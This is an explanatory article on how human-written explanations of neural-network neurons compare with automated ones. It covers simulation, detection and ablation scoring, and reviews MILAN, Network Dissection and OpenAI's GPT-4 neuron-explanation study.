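# Human baselines for neuron explanations: how people compare with automated explainers

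## What a neuron explanation is and how it is scored

A human baseline for neuron explanations measures how well people describe in words what one small part of a neural network responds to, a task that language models now mostly do. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, collect these baselines to judge automated methods. If a method describes parts of a network about as well as a careful person does, researchers have some reason to trust it with the great majority of parts, which no person will ever look at. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) count 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model by current standards.

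Researchers compare human and automated explanations using several measures, which reward somewhat different things. People can take part by writing explanations or by evaluating them.

### Neurons, features and exemplars

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other units and outputs one number, its activation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its neurons outputs one activation per token. A neuron in a vision network outputs one activation for an image, or one for each region of the image.

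A neuron explanation is a short description in words of what the neuron responds to. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 8 on "Tuesday", 10 on "Friday" and 0 on every other token in the text "the Tuesday morning or Friday evening", where each word is one token. An obvious candidate explanation is "days of the week".

Real neurons rarely fit a simple explanation. Many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* adds that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short description, or that the neuron may represent a single concept for which people have no word. In such cases, an explanation may score low because the neuron is hard to describe, whether a person or a model wrote it.

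Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around polysemantic neurons. An SAE is a small network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe it as a network whose one hidden layer is several times wider than its input, with only a small fraction of the hidden units (fewer than 60 in their work) active at a time. A feature has an activation on each token, as a neuron does, but researchers hope that each feature represents only one thing. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call neurons, SAE features and other directions inside a network "units", meaning anything that yields a single number for a given input. The same methods of explaining and scoring therefore apply to all of them.

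Nobody can tell how a neuron behaves from its connections, so the explainer (the person or model that writes the explanation) works from exemplars, the texts or images that activate the neuron most.

Some features are hard to explain this way. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that causes the model to produce words related to reputation, while the texts that trigger it have no simple description. Such a feature is output-centric, meaning that its effect on the model's next token describes it better than the input does. An explainer who sees only exemplars has to infer that effect from the texts leading up to it.

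### Explaining, simulating, scoring

In the automated procedure, researchers run a large body of text through the network, record the activations and pick out exemplars for each neuron or feature. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, available as the Delphi software, draws on ten million tokens and gives the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. The explainer then writes a phrase or sentence describing what the excerpts have in common.

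The layout of the excerpts varies. In the early format, each token stood on its own line beside its activation. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) objected in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that this took about four times as many tokens as the text itself and was hard for a human to follow. They tried showing the plain text instead, with brackets around the strongly activating tokens or a list of those tokens underneath. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, also marks tokens inside running text. In three of its sample excerpts, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most readers would recognize these as idioms without seeing the activation values.

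The choice of excerpts matters as much as their layout. Paulo and colleagues warn that an explainer who sees only the most strongly activating excerpts tends to write a concise explanation that fits them but misses the weaker activations. Excerpts drawn evenly from the whole range of activation can instead lead the explainer to write a description so general that it means little.

An explanation that sounds right may still be wrong, so the next step is to test it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, introduced a test called simulation. A simulator, which may be a model or a person, receives the explanation and some new texts without their activations. The simulator predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and researchers rescale the real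 activations to the same range. When the simulator is a language model, its prediction can be an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the model gives each.

Explanations must be scored on new texts because an explainer can describe coincidental features of the excerpts it saw. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ask that the scoring data not overlap with the data used to produce the explanation.

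The last step compares the predictions with the real activations. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers. With aᵢ for the real activation on token i, pᵢ for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for the two averages, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

The score is 1 when predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0 when the predictions are no better than chance, and negative when they run the wrong way. Suppose that one simulator works from "days of the week" and another from the broader "words about time":

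| | the | Tuesday | morning | or | Friday | evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Prediction from "days of the week" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Prediction from "words about time" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The real activations average 3, and their squared distances from that average add up to 110. The corresponding sum is 133.3 for each row of predictions, so the denominator is √(110 × 133.3), or 121.1, for both explanations. The numerator is 120 for the precise explanation and 60 for the broad one, so the scores are 120/121.1, about 0.99, and 60/121.1, about 0.50.

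Predicting 10 where the true value was 8 barely lowered the precise explanation's score. The two false alarms on "morning" and "evening" halved the score of the broad one. The score is a correlation, so it measures whether the highs and lows fall in the right places and in roughly the right proportions. Dividing every prediction by 10 would not change it.

### Too broad and too narrow

Precision and recall measure two different ways an explanation can fail. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the explanation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treat an explanation as a set of strings and test whether the neuron activates on all of them and on nothing else. They count a Type I error when a string fits the explanation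 but does not activate the neuron, and a Type II error when the neuron activates on a string that does not fit.

Of the six tokens, the neuron activates on two, both among the four that "words about time" covers. That explanation therefore has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, while "Friday" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Two common ways of combining precision and recall give the explanations equal scores. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67 for both. Intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either) is 0.5 for both. The correlation would be higher for "Friday", at about 0.73 compared with 0.50 for "words about time". Which explanation is better depends on its intended use.

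Both measures also depend on a rule for when a neuron counts as active. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero. Other researchers count only the top few per cent of activations, which raises the recall of a description that fits only the strongest ones.

In the example, the broad explanation scored lower because the text happened to contain "morning" and "evening". Without such near misses, a simulator would have made the same predictions from either explanation. Neurons activate rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activations to predict. Scorers therefore usually mix the texts that activate the neuron most with a few random ones. The random texts are meant to penalise broad descriptions, as Choi and colleagues put it, because a simulator given a broad description will predict activity in them where there is none.

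Huang and colleagues show why this safeguard is weak. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. A score based on five top texts and five random ones will reveal the error only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share n of all texts contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − n)⁵, or roughly 5n when n is small. If one text in a thousand contains it, the error goes undetected about 99.5 per cent of the time, and the explanation can get a perfect score. In the researchers' own test, a language model lists words and phrases that fit the explanation and puts them into sentences, and the researchers count how many of these sentences activate the neuron.

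### Detection, fuzzing, embedding and other scores

Simulation is also slow, since it requires predicting an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is wasted on SAE features, which are inactive on nearly all tokens, because knowing whether a feature is active already captures most of what there is to predict. They prefer to use an explanation as a yes-or-no test of whether the feature is active.

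In detection, a scorer reads the explanation and a set of whole texts and says which texts activate the feature. The detection score is the scorer's accuracy. EleutherAI uses 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random texts that do not activate the feature. A scorer who always said yes would be right on 71 per cent of them. EleutherAI therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of text, which would be 50 per cent for that scorer. The scorer does not have to identify where in a text the feature activates. Given the explanation "days of the week", a scorer need only recognise that the text contains one.

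Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies where in a text the feature activates. The scorer sees texts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether these are the activating ones. For example, the right answer is yes if "Tuesday" and "Friday" are highlighted and no if "the" and "or" are. In EleutherAI's version, five highlightings in seven are correct, and the false ones fall on randomly chosen tokens that do not activate the feature. A scorer given the explanation "words about time" would judge both examples correctly and would err only if the false highlights fell on words like "morning" or "evening". As in simulation, random counterexamples seldom test the boundary of a concept. A gap between fuzzing and detection scores can still be informative. According to Paulo and colleagues, an explanation that names the right tokens but leaves out the context they need can do well on fuzzing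 and worse on detection.

The embedding score uses an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, instead of a reader. The similarity between the encoded explanation and each encoded candidate text determines which texts count as matches. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text is more similar to the explanation than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Chance is 0.5. Some papers, including *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), also report detection and fuzzing on this scale. A detection score of 0.5 may therefore be no better than chance, while a simulation score of 0.5 is well above chance.

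Researchers also use several other scores. In generation scoring, a model writes new texts from the explanation, and the score is how many of them activate the feature. Surprisal scoring measures whether a language model predicts activating texts better when given the explanation than when given an unrelated stock explanation. For output-centric features, Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring. They alter the feature while the model that contains it writes, then measure how much more likely the explanation seems to a scorer given the altered text than given the ordinary text.

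Ablation scoring is also based on the model's output. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the output changes. They compare that change with the one caused by fixing the neuron at its average value. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they preserve it no better than the average value does.

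Researchers can also score an explanation without using the neuron, by comparing its wording with a reference explanation, for instance by the similarity of their embeddings, as Lee and colleagues did in one of their tests. This is sound when the right answer is known in advance, as with artificial neurons whose behaviour someone has designed. But if another explainer wrote the reference, the score measures only agreement with that explainer, and an explanation that improves on the reference gets a lower score for differing from it.

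### Three jobs for a person

People can write explanations, predict activations from them, or judge which explanation is better. Bills and colleagues thank contractors who both wrote and evaluated explanations, so a single project may need people for more than one of these tasks.

A writer looks at exemplars and tries to describe the pattern. Another person, or often a language model acting as a simulator, then scores the explanation. A human writer's low score is therefore hard to interpret. The writer may have misjudged the neuron, or may have described it in a way that another person would understand but the simulator did not. Wording can be ambiguous even to people. Huang and colleagues point out that English speakers disagree on whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes the end years, and remark that explanations often need explanations of their own.

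A predictor applies a given explanation to new text. This is the simulator's job, and people can also do detection and fuzzing, which are simpler versions of the same task. The predictor has to read carefully and have some sense of what the explanation's writer meant, but doesn't have to discover what the neuron responds to. A human baseline for this task therefore compares a person with the model that scores explanations, not the model that writes them.

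Judges may rank competing explanations of the same neuron while looking at its activations. In the study by Lee and colleagues, judges rated each explanation from 1 to 5 and picked the best, without knowing which method had produced each one. In other studies, judges see the exemplars and say whether a given explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this second task measures only recall. They imagine a neuron that activates on pictures of dogs and cats but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Raters who see only the dogs and cats will agree that "animal" fits every picture, so it scores as well as the correct explanation, "pet".

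A baseline for one of these jobs doesn't directly measure performance on the others. People might write worse explanations than a model but make better predictions, or recognise a good explanation they would never have thought of. A claim that a method has "reached human level" should specify which job it refers to.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Even within one job the outcome depends on the conditions. For automated scores, van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum list of things to report: the body of text, the number of activating examples and the way of choosing them, the number of independent random draws, the explainer model and its version, and some measure of how stable the scores are. They ask for this because such choices can move a score by themselves. A comparison with people inherits the whole list and adds to it. Both sides should work on the same neurons,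 and beyond that a study has to fix, or at least state, the following:

- The evidence. Both sides need the same exemplars, in the same number and from the same part of the activation range. A model can take in forty excerpts with exact activations, while a person may get through ten and skim the figures. Identical data in an unreadable layout is hardly equal evidence.

- The tools. An explainer who can write a new input and watch the neuron's reaction is doing an experiment, and one who reads exemplars is not. Atkinson and Feucht describe a study in which people received the same instructions and the same programming interface as an automated agent, which is about as close a match as anyone could ask for.

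- Time. A person's answer after one minute differs from the same person's answer after twenty, and the fiftieth neuron of an afternoon may get less attention than the first.

- The number of attempts. Choi and colleagues have the explainer produce many candidate descriptions, score them all and keep the best. The best of 25 attempts will usually beat a single attempt by an equally skilled writer, so a person who writes one description is competing with the pick of a batch.

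- Sight of the score. Someone who can see the score and revise will learn what the scorer rewards. Someone who cannot will write what seems true or useful, and EleutherAI cautions that people's explanations do not always aim at high detection and fuzzing scores. If only one side has the score in view, part of any gap between them reflects practice at the test.

- The people's expertise. Crowd workers, trained contractors and interpretability researchers are different yardsticks. Lee and colleagues used five of their own number as judges because they thought the task too demanding for crowdsourcing. That brought in expertise, at the price of judges with a stake in the outcome, and blinding removes only some of that problem.

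- The scorer. The same person or model has to score both sides, on the same texts. A model that scores explanations might also handle the phrasing of other models more easily than that of people, especially if its developers trained it on explanations that models wrote. Having people score a sample of both sides as well is one way to find out.

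## Crowd workers who described vision neurons for MILAN

People named neurons in vision networks before programs did. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label the neurons of two image classifiers, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each neuron, workers looked at the 60 image segments that activated it most and named their common theme in their own words. They then marked the segments that did not fit and placed the theme on one of six levels, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. As a check, the researchers added three images that did not belong, which workers had to mark before submitting the task.

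In each layer, about 60 per cent of neurons got a label that fitted more than 75 per cent of their images. Zhou and colleagues call the share of a neuron's images that fit its label "precision", but in the terms used above it is recall. The labels were the study's finding, and there was no automated method to compare them with.

That changed with *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Their program uses images labeled for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. It takes the regions where a neuron is most active, computes their intersection over union with the regions showing each concept, and labels the neuron with the best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. To check the results, the researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers 15 images with highlighted patches and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested the phrases from 2014 in the same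 way and called those phrases "ground-truth interpretations".

The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), adds that three people each wrote a phrase for every neuron. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, if all three differed, the one whose writer was most confident. Raters did not know whether a phrase came from a person or the program. In the last of the five layers, they accepted 91 per cent of the human phrases and 71 per cent of the program's. In the first layer, the figures were 82 and 37 per cent. The program did worst on textures. For the last layer's 23 texture neurons, raters accepted 39 per cent of its phrases and 96 per cent of the human ones. It did slightly better than people on the 21 scene neurons, with 86 per cent accepted compared with 81.

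The overall figures overstate how well the crowd workers did, because the comparison included only the 882 of 1,376 neurons whose human descriptions raters had already accepted. The program was also limited to choosing labels from its list. It labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and it is unclear which label was wrong.

### Sixty thousand descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes its own phrases to describe neurons, and MILANNOTATIONS, the human descriptions it was trained on. The dataset covers 20,272 neurons from seven networks: four image classifiers, two networks that generate images, and one that learned from images without labels. Three crowd workers described each neuron, for a total of about 60,000 descriptions.

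Like MILAN, workers saw the 15 images that activated the neuron most, with the most active regions highlighted. They were asked to summarise everything inside those regions in one sentence, and were told that the regions might show one thing or several. To take part, workers needed a good record on earlier tasks and had to pick the best description for two practice neurons. They had up to an hour for each neuron but took about 30 seconds, and earned 8 cents per neuron. Their descriptions averaged 4.5 words.

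This set-up encourages broad descriptions because the workers had to cover everything they saw and, like the raters who accept "animal" for "pet", never saw an image that left the neuron inactive. Hernandez and colleagues found such descriptions in their own data and call them "accurate, but generic". For example, workers described one neuron as responding to text, when it responds specifically to text on screens.

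### How MILAN favours specific descriptions

If MILAN simply produced the description a worker would be most likely to write, it would inherit this habit. It therefore looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much likelier a description becomes once the exemplars are known. For a description d and a set of exemplars E,

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

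Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person who sees E would write d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d about any neuron at all. MILAN estimates p(d | E) with an image-captioning network adapted to take 15 images and their highlighted regions at once. It estimates p(d) with a small language model trained only on the text of the workers' descriptions.

Suppose that 10 per cent of workers would describe the screen neuron as "text" and 5 per cent as "text on screens", while across all neurons 2 per cent of descriptions are "text" and 0.02 per cent are "text on screens". "Text" is the most likely description of this neuron, but it is only 5 times more likely than usual, whereas "text on screens" is 250 times more likely than usual. With natural logarithms, the PMI is 1.6 for "text" and 5.5 for "text on screens", so ranking by PMI strongly favours the more specific description.

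In practice the full formula produced clumsy sentences, because subtracting log p(d) also penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore gave that term less weight:

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

MILAN first searches for likely descriptions and then applies this formula to the 50 candidates that remain. In the example, "text" now scores −1.5 and "text on screens" −1.3, so the specific description still scores slightly higher. If one description is half as likely as another given the exemplars, it has to be more than 32 times as rare overall to score higher under the weighted formula, compared with more than twice as rare under the full formula.

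MILAN's preference for specific descriptions is therefore mild, and its output was in some ways plainer than the workers'. MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while the workers used 4,600.

### How far the workers agreed

Hernandez and colleagues compared descriptions with BERTScore. It uses a language model's numerical representations of words to pair each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, then combines the similarities into one score.

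For some neurons, all the workers gave nearly the same description. Hernandez and colleagues show one that was described as "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". For another neuron, the three workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". These could all be attempts to describe the same pattern, but one names objects, one a texture and one a geometric arrangement, so comparing their wording shows little overlap.

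Average agreement between workers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. The table compares this with the agreement between the workers and three automated methods on four networks. For each row, MILAN had learned only from the other six networks. "Captioning alone" is MILAN without the PMI step.

| Network and training images | Between workers | Network Dissection | Captioning alone | MILAN |
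|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, objects | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, scenes | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The PMI step helped on every network, though by only 0.01 on the last. Surprisingly, the first column shows that MILAN agreed with the workers more than they agreed with each other. Even Network Dissection, which uses one-word labels from a fixed list, did about as well as a second worker, even though blind raters had seen a wide gap between its labels and human ones.

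These scores don't establish that MILAN describes neurons better than people do. The columns may not be comparable. If the researchers scored each method against the closest of the three human descriptions, its score would be higher than an average over pairs of workers. Wording also affects the scores, and MILAN learned its phrasing from the same pool of workers who supplied the answers. Compositional Explanations, an older method that writes logical formulas with "and", "or" and "not", scored between 0.01 and 0.03, probably in part because Mechanical Turk workers don't write that way.

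There is also a statistical reason, which would apply even with perfectly matched columns. Suppose that 60 per cent of workers would describe a neuron as "lines", and that four other descriptions would get 10 per cent each. Two random workers would write the same thing with probability 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 0.40. A program that answers "lines" would match a random worker 60 per cent of the time, which is the highest rate any program could reach, however well it describes the neuron. If one of the rarer descriptions is correct, a program that gives it would match only 10 per cent of workers.

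Disagreement between people therefore limits every method's score. If two people give the same answer with probability A, the best possible rate of matching one person lies between A and √A, here between 0.40 and 0.63. Only the most popular answer achieves this rate, whether or not it is correct. BERTScore gives partial credit, so these bounds do not apply exactly, but a description close to what most people would write can still agree with each of them better than they agree with each other.

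Later researchers still treated the workers' descriptions as the correct answers, and MILAN became a standard baseline, including for MAIA, an automated agent that experiments on neurons. *DeViL* (2023) reports average BERTScores of 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for a captioning method called ClipCap and 0.382 for its own method. With labels this inconsistent, a lead of 0.001 is not meaningful, although DeViL also beat ClipCap on the other language measures. MILAN also depends on the labels, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that the need for a hand-collected dataset limits MILAN's use on other tasks.

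### One word for every neuron

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, tested the use of the workers' descriptions as reference answers. They gave every neuron the same uninformative label, "depictions", and measured how similar it was to the workers' descriptions.

The researchers were evaluating their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, which captions a neuron's top images, has a language model summarise the captions, and tests the candidate descriptions on newly generated images. They compared it with MILAN and with CLIP-Dissect, which picks a label from a word list. The test covered 103 ResNet neurons. They kept only neurons for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar, so the sample favoured the dataset of human descriptions. They compared descriptions using BERTScore and the cosine similarity of their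 embeddings from two text encoders, CLIP and mpnet.

| Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" | Between workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| mpnet similarity | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.848 |

The BERTScores are much higher than in the earlier table, most likely because Hernandez and colleagues rescaled theirs so that unrelated texts score about zero. The two sets of figures are not comparable.

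"Depictions" beat all three methods on every measure overall. It also beat a second worker on two of the three measures, scoring twice as high on mpnet similarity. In the last of the four layers, however, Describe-and-Dissect scored higher than "Depictions" on BERTScore (0.854 to 0.848) and very slightly higher on CLIP similarity (0.7825 to 0.7820). The ranking of the real methods also depended on the measure. CLIP-Dissect came last of the three on two measures and first on the other.

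Bai and colleagues blame noise and disagreement in the human descriptions, and conclude that the dataset is unreliable as a ground truth. The worked example above shows how this can happen. When people's descriptions vary widely, an answer loosely related to all of them does best, and a word like "depictions" is loosely related to almost anything a person might write about a picture.

The measures are probably partly at fault. Bai and colleagues also tested their method on the output neurons of another ResNet, where each neuron stands for one class and the right answer is known. Its mpnet similarity to the class names was 0.459, compared with 0.109 to the workers' descriptions, so mpnet can detect a match. BERTScore fell from 0.849 against the workers' descriptions to 0.829 against the correct names, even though output neurons are easier to describe, which makes it a poor guide to whether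 a description is right. Scoring "depictions" against the class names as well would help to distinguish problems with the labels from problems with the measures.

The workers' descriptions were still useful. MILAN learned to describe neurons from them, and its descriptions were specific enough to help repair a network. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8 per cent on test images with random class names. They then found the neurons whose MILAN descriptions mentioned text, words or letters, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Choosing which neurons to delete from the whole network, without using the descriptions, raised it by less than one point.

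Bai and colleagues ran a similar test. They took the name of a class outside the network's training classes, found the neuron with the closest description, and measured how well its activation picked out images of that class. On a scale where chance is 0.5, neurons chosen using MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.59 and 0.65 on three image collections, and those chosen using Describe-and-Dissect's scored between 0.70 and 0.74. This test separates the two methods more clearly than similarity to the workers' descriptions did, and a description cannot score higher on it just for being popular.

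A study that uses human descriptions as its reference should at least report how a second person would score, and how a constant answer such as "depictions" for every neuron would score. A method that cannot score higher than the constant answer has not shown that it describes individual neurons. To find out whether people or programs describe neurons better, researchers have to score both against the neuron's activations.

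## OpenAI's contractors against GPT-4

In May 2023, OpenAI compared human and GPT-4 explanations of neurons in a language model. It had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and scored the explanations by simulation. It also asked contractors to write explanations. The contractors' explanations scored higher, averaging 0.18 to GPT-4's 0.15, but both averages are very low when the maximum is 1.

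### How GPT-4 explained and simulated neurons

The researchers gave GPT-4 the texts that activated each neuron most, because they had found these more useful for explaining neurons than random texts. According to Lee and colleagues, the texts came from 60,000 excerpts of GPT-2's training data, each 64 tokens long, and GPT-4 was given the top five for each neuron. Atkinson and Feucht instead report the top 20 out of 50,000.

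A Chinese summary of the paper, *大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining large language models"), reproduces the prompt. The prompt lists each token next to its activation, rescaled so that the highest activation recorded for the neuron becomes 10 and negative values become 0. If fewer than a fifth of the tokens are active, it lists the active ones again. In one sample, the active tokens are "together" (3), "ness" (7) and "town" (1), and the explanation is "phrases related to community".

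The prompt also gave GPT-4 a few other neurons as examples, with explanations that the researchers had written. The sample explanation begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". This wording calls for a single theme, so it suits polysemantic neurons poorly.

GPT-4 was also the simulator. Predicting the neuron's activation one token at a time was slow, so the researchers designed a prompt that let the model predict the activations for every token in a text at once. They usually scored each explanation on five of the neuron's top-activating texts and five random ones.

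The simulation score, r, also indicates how much of a neuron's behaviour an explanation accounts for. The researchers rescaled the predictions so that their mean matched the real mean and their standard deviation was r times the real one. This maximises the share of variance explained, which is then r². An explanation that scores 0.8 therefore accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activations, and one that scores 0.15 for about 2 per cent.

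### The contractors' lead

Steven Bills, the paper's first author, built the interface for collecting the contractors' explanations and analysed the results. His colleagues Nick Cammarata and William Saunders had set up earlier baselines in which researchers wrote the explanations.

OpenAI's announcement said only that "even GPT‑4 gives worse explanations than humans". The two averages appear in lecture slides from National Taiwan University, *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"). *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's activation data, also gives an average of 0.15 for GPT-4 and says the human explanations scored low too.

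Contractors could hardly have explained all 307,200 neurons, so their average score must come from a sample. If that sample was small, a lead of 0.03 could be due to chance. When Lee and colleagues later had GPT-4 explain 480 random neurons from the same model, the standard error of the average score was about 0.005, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.1 between neurons. With that much variation, a difference of 0.03 between two groups of 100 neurons would arise by chance about once in 30 comparisons. With 20 neurons in each group, it would happen about a third of the time. If the contractors and GPT-4 explained the same neurons, smaller samples would be enough to distinguish a real difference from chance.

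Even if the lead is real, it is small. An explanation that scores 0.18 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation, compared with 2 per cent at 0.15.

The difference between people and GPT-4 is clearer for some individual neurons. In the Taiwanese slides, GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", while a person said it responds when there is a spelling mistake earlier in the text. GPT-4 described another as responding to "numbers, ordinal terms, and possessive constructions", while a person saw that it activates when a pattern is broken. In both cases GPT-4 listed the kinds of words on which the neuron happened to activate, while the person noticed what had come before them.

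These examples show what a person can find, but not how often contractors found it. Bills himself discovered the pattern-break neuron. Another researcher, Dan Mossing, looked for cases that a simple table of tokens and their average activations could not explain, and found neurons that respond to similes.

### Whether people agreed with the scores

A high simulation score shows that GPT-4 can use an explanation, but a person might find it useless. Atkinson and Feucht mention the concern that an explainer could produce wording that helps a simulator predict activations but means little to people. To check for this, OpenAI's researchers asked contractors to judge explanations as well as write them.

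The contractors saw the same texts as the simulator, including top-activating and random ones, with the activations marked in colour. They rated and ranked five explanations by how well each captured the pattern. GPT-4's explanations of a given neuron tended to be similar, so the researchers varied the examples in the prompt or asked for a numbered list of possible explanations. The contractors generally preferred the explanations with higher simulation scores.

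This is good evidence against a private code, but it doesn't show that people would have preferred the contractors' explanations to GPT-4's. The researchers used a model to generate the explanations that people compared, so the ratings test the score rather than the human baseline.

Atkinson and Feucht report that the researchers' larger simulators did better but had not reached human performance, as measured by human evaluation. This shortfall probably lowers the score of a good explanation for the spelling-mistake neuron, since the simulator would have to find the mistake before it could predict the neuron's activations. If people's explanations depend on context like this more often than GPT-4's do, an imperfect simulator would hide part of their advantage.

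### Ablation scoring

Simulation also leaves open whether an explanation captures what matters to the network. Ablation scoring, in which the simulated activations replace the real ones inside GPT-2, tests this. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, written here in slightly simpler notation:

ablation score = 1 − E[ D(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x)) ] / E[ D(m(x, n = μ), m(x)) ]

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, which is a probability for each possible next token. In m(x, n = s(x)), neuron n's activations are replaced with the simulated activations s(x), and in m(x, n = μ) they are replaced with the neuron's average activation μ. E is the average over texts.

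D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the positions in the text. For probabilities P and Q, with M as their midpoint (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where the sums run over all possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical.

Suppose fixing a neuron at its average activation changes the output by 0.05, and replacing its activations with the simulated ones changes it by 0.02. The ablation score is 1 − 0.02/0.05, or 0.6. The score is negative if the simulated activations change the output more than the average does.

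Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used it mainly to check the correlation score. The two scores rose together on average, but a high correlation score did not guarantee a high ablation score. According to *大语言模型的解释*, explanations with a correlation score of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only 0.6 on a mixture of top and random texts, and 0.3 on random texts alone.

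An explanation with a correlation of 0.9 accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activations. On random text, however, such an explanation prevented only 30 per cent of the change in the model's output that came from fixing the neuron at its average, so the remaining errors evidently matter a good deal. At correlations of 0.15 or 0.18, neither GPT-4's explanations nor the contractors' are likely to preserve much of what a neuron contributes.

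### Neuron puzzles

With a real neuron, nobody knows how good the best possible explanation would be. The researchers therefore designed neuron puzzles, artificial activation patterns with a known answer, so that an explainer's failure can't be due to the neuron having no describable role. One person, Rajan Troll, provided the human baseline for the 19 puzzles. A single person's answers can show that people can solve a puzzle, but not how much people differ.

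Lee and colleagues later used the puzzles to compare prompts. They had models write three explanations for each puzzle and measured how similar the explanations' embeddings were to those of the correct answers. With OpenAI's original prompt, the average similarity was 0.842 for GPT-3.5, an earlier and cheaper model, and 0.856 for GPT-4. Listing the active tokens after the plain text raised these averages to 0.850 and 0.866, but the gains were of borderline statistical significance.

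These figures measure similarity and can't be read as success rates. On random real neurons, most of which have no good explanation, GPT-3.5's descriptions had a similarity of 0.82 to OpenAI's. Almost any two neuron explanations seem to score high on this measure, so a similarity of 0.86 does not show how many puzzles GPT-4 solved. Having judges mark each answer right or wrong would give a clearer result.

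### Weak explainers or neurons without short descriptions

The low scores on real neurons may mean that GPT-4 and the contractors missed patterns that a better explainer would find, or that most neurons have no pattern that fits into a short sentence.

The contractors' lead supports the first possibility, since it shows that GPT-4 missed better explanations. Scores also rose when OpenAI used more capable models as explainers, and when it asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, noticed that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad, which a more careful writer could avoid.

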